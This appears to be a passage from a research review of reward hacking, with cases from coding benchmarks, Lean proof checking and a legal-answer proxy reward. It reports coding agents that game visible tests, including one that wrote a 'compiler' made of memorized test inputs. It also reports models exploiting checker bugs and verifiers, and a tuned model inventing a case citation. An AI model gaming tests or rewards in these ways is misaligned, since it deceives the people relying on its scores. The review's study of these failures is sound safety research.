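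Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. With the agent Claude Code, hidden-test scores were 43 to 48 percentage points lower than visible-test scores, depending on the search strategy. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, although size predicted the gap only loosely. More search did not reliably close the gap.

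Zhao and colleagues define reward hacking too broadly by counting the whole gap as hacking. One agent was clearly hacking when it wrote a "compiler" that was a 2,900-line table of memorized test inputs. But a program can also fail the hidden tests because the agent made mistakes while trying to get the features to work together. *EvilGenie* (2025) looked for gaming directly and found it in all three commercial coding agents it examined, far more often on ambiguous problems than on clear ones.

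Tests can also leave out qualities that matter to the people who maintain the code, as METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) shows. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 AI-written code changes without knowing their source. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. After adjusting for this strictness, METR found that the maintainers would reject about half of the AI changes that had passed the automatic tests. Some changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code, and others were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Tests can measure function accurately without measuring style, just as GenEval doesn't measure realism. The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to revise their work,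 so current agents may do better.

Flawed tests can reject correct solutions and accept incorrect ones. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audited the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks, which AI agents and human engineers then examined separately, with five engineers per task. The agent-assisted review judged 27.4% of the benchmark's tasks to be broken, while the engineers put the figure at 34.1%. Some tests required details that the task never mentioned, and others covered so little that an incomplete fix could pass. The best models had reached a pass rate of 80.3%. By the lower estimate of broken tasks, 72.6% of the benchmark was sound, so at least 7.7 percentage points of that score came from broken tasks.

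### What a proof checker guarantees

Formal proof comes closest to a fully verifiable reward. The core of the proof assistant Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, so a checked proof establishes its formal statement. The remaining risk is that the formal statement differs from what the problem's author meant.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports automatic checks on about 10,000 problems from five Lean benchmarks and their variants. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, of which 398 came with a mechanical demonstration of the fault, such as a counterexample. Many variants overlap, so these counts are not error rates. One problem had contradictory assumptions, which allowed a trivial proof to pass. Another was false because two variables were swapped in its source text, so even a perfect prover would fail.

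The software around the checker can fail too. A bug in older versions of Lean let a command report success when the core had not checked the proof in the normal way, and at least three published proofs by the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on the bug. Lean's developers have since fixed it.

Automatic judges can miss bad translations of mathematics into formal language. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) found mismatches between the informal and formal versions of more than half of the 488 competition problems in a benchmark. A language-model judge approved about 97% of one system's translations into Lean, while human reviewers approved only 66%. *AI4SLT* (2026), which describes building a Lean library for statistics, reports three misstated goals that survived several rounds of AI review before a person caught them by constructing counterexamples.

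These faults don't undermine checked proofs, but they mean a person has to read the statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof and needs checking only once. A person who wants to confirm GenEval's scores has no such shortcut and has to look at the pictures.

### A legal proxy with both curves recorded

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk trained Qwen3-8B on a proxy that did not measure correctness at all, and recorded the true reward alongside it. The model answered yes-or-no legal questions, and the proxy scored each response by

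$$r_{\text{proxy}}=1.0\,\tilde c+0.7\,\tilde l+0.3\,\tilde w$$

where c̃, l̃ and w̃ stand for the number of citations, legal terms and words. Each is measured in standard deviations from the original model's average and capped at three in either direction. The true reward, which did not affect training, was +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for a response without a usable answer.

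Over about 15,000 scored responses, the smoothed proxy rose from about −0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero. In the second half of training, the proxy averaged 1.02 and the true reward averaged 0.03.

The true reward curve is flat even though accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%. The original model was right on 50% of the questions, wrong on 40% and gave no usable answer on 10%, for an average true reward of 0.10. The tuned model was right on 7.2%, wrong on 3.7% and gave no usable answer on 89.1%, for an average of 0.035. A model that guesses and a model that rarely answers can therefore get almost the same true reward. Anyone who plotted only that curve would conclude that training had done little harm, so the choice of gold measure matters even when it is based on correct labels.

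The answers were probably missing because the responses were cut off. The prompt required the answer on the last line, and responses could not exceed 256 tokens. The proxy kept rewarding length up to about 308 words, more than would fit, and the average response grew from 107 to 193 words, filling the available space. The model may also have learned not to commit to an answer, but Sahoo and Shenk did not rerun the test with a higher limit to find out. A bare "Answer: Yes" scored about −1.1 on the proxy even when it was correct.

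A case this contrived can't show how much damage to expect from a reward like GenEval's, which does measure part of the goal. The experiment also used only one model, one random seed and one set of weights. But it does illustrate how a rewarded feature can take up space that an unrewarded one needs, which also happened when a model trained with Flow-GRPO drew the requested lettering so large that it crowded out the rest of the scene.

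Sahoo and Shenk also designed a monitoring score to flag responses that merely looked lawyerly. The score turned out to depend mostly on length, which the proxy rewarded, so after training it was close to its maximum for almost every response and could no longer separate good responses from bad ones.

### Which lessons carry over

The need for an independent check carries over best. GPT-4o's scores revealed that the mathematics verifier was being exploited, and hidden tests revealed programs that worked only one feature at a time. Independence is also hard to achieve with language-model judges. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones, because their errors were correlated. Adding judges of the same kind therefore has limited value, as does adding similar image scorers.

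Two models can have equal scores but produce outputs of different quality, as Liu and colleagues' two GenEval models did. The same can happen in text, where the coding agents' visible scores were nearly equal while their hidden scores were far apart. In both settings, the training or visible score was close to its ceiling and could no longer separate good outputs from bad ones.

GenEval's narrow prompts hide the loss of backgrounds in images, but there is less evidence that narrow prompts hide damage in text. The closest parallel is a study in the review in which training Llama-3.2-3B with an error-prone checker and no correction lowered its score on a separate science test from 73.9 to 43.9. That drop would not have shown up in the training reward, but the study does not show that short or simple prompts caused it.

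*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka et al., 2026) explains why labels on typical outputs can miss the errors that training will exploit. Suppose the original model produces a certain bad output once in 1,000 tries, and the scorer rates it 1 point above everything else. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the formula for the ideal penalized model multiplies the odds of that output by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so it makes up about 96% of that model's outputs. Yet a random sample of 100 outputs from the original model has a 90% chance of containing no example of it.

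Their remedy is to sample from a model already optimized against the current scorer, giving extra weight to rare outputs, and to have experts label those samples before the final training. In experiments on clinical notes and on a task about flattery, correcting the scorer with labels on typical outputs did not remove the reward hacking, while labels chosen by their method reduced it. The argument doesn't depend on the outputs being text, so for image rewards it supports labelling high-scoring pictures from a tuned generator as well as a random sample from the original.

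### What pictures cannot show

The agents in *SpecBench* repeatedly ran tests, read the error messages and changed their plans, so they could adjust a program to the visible tests within a single task. An image generator goes through many denoising steps but gets no such feedback between them, so it can adapt to its scorer only through training or through selection by another program. Image experiments therefore provide little evidence about how errors build up over a long task, or about what happens when an early shortcut limits later choices. Gupta and Joshi also found no training studies of checkers for agents like those in *SpecBench*, only audits.

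Most image experiments also lack written reasoning. A picture of four giraffes satisfies a prompt for four giraffes however the generator produced it, but a correct mathematical answer may rest on an invalid argument, and an answer checker would still reward it. Scoring each step of the reasoning introduces other errors. In one study in the review, 43% of the reward gained by training on such a scorer disappeared when the researchers rephrased the responses, which means that much of the gain had come from wording.

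The largest difference is that almost anyone can check an image by counting the turtles in it, while judging a clinical note takes a clinician. After training, the legal model cited a case called "Bowers v. Hardy", which resembles the real *Bowers v. Hardwick* closely enough to mislead a casual reader. Even expert judgment can be an uncertain gold measure. In METR's study, maintainers rejected almost a third of the human changes that their projects had already merged. Studies with compositional images avoid most of this difficulty, so the gap between score and goal is easy to measure, but they don't provide an estimate of how often people would miss that gap in specialist work.
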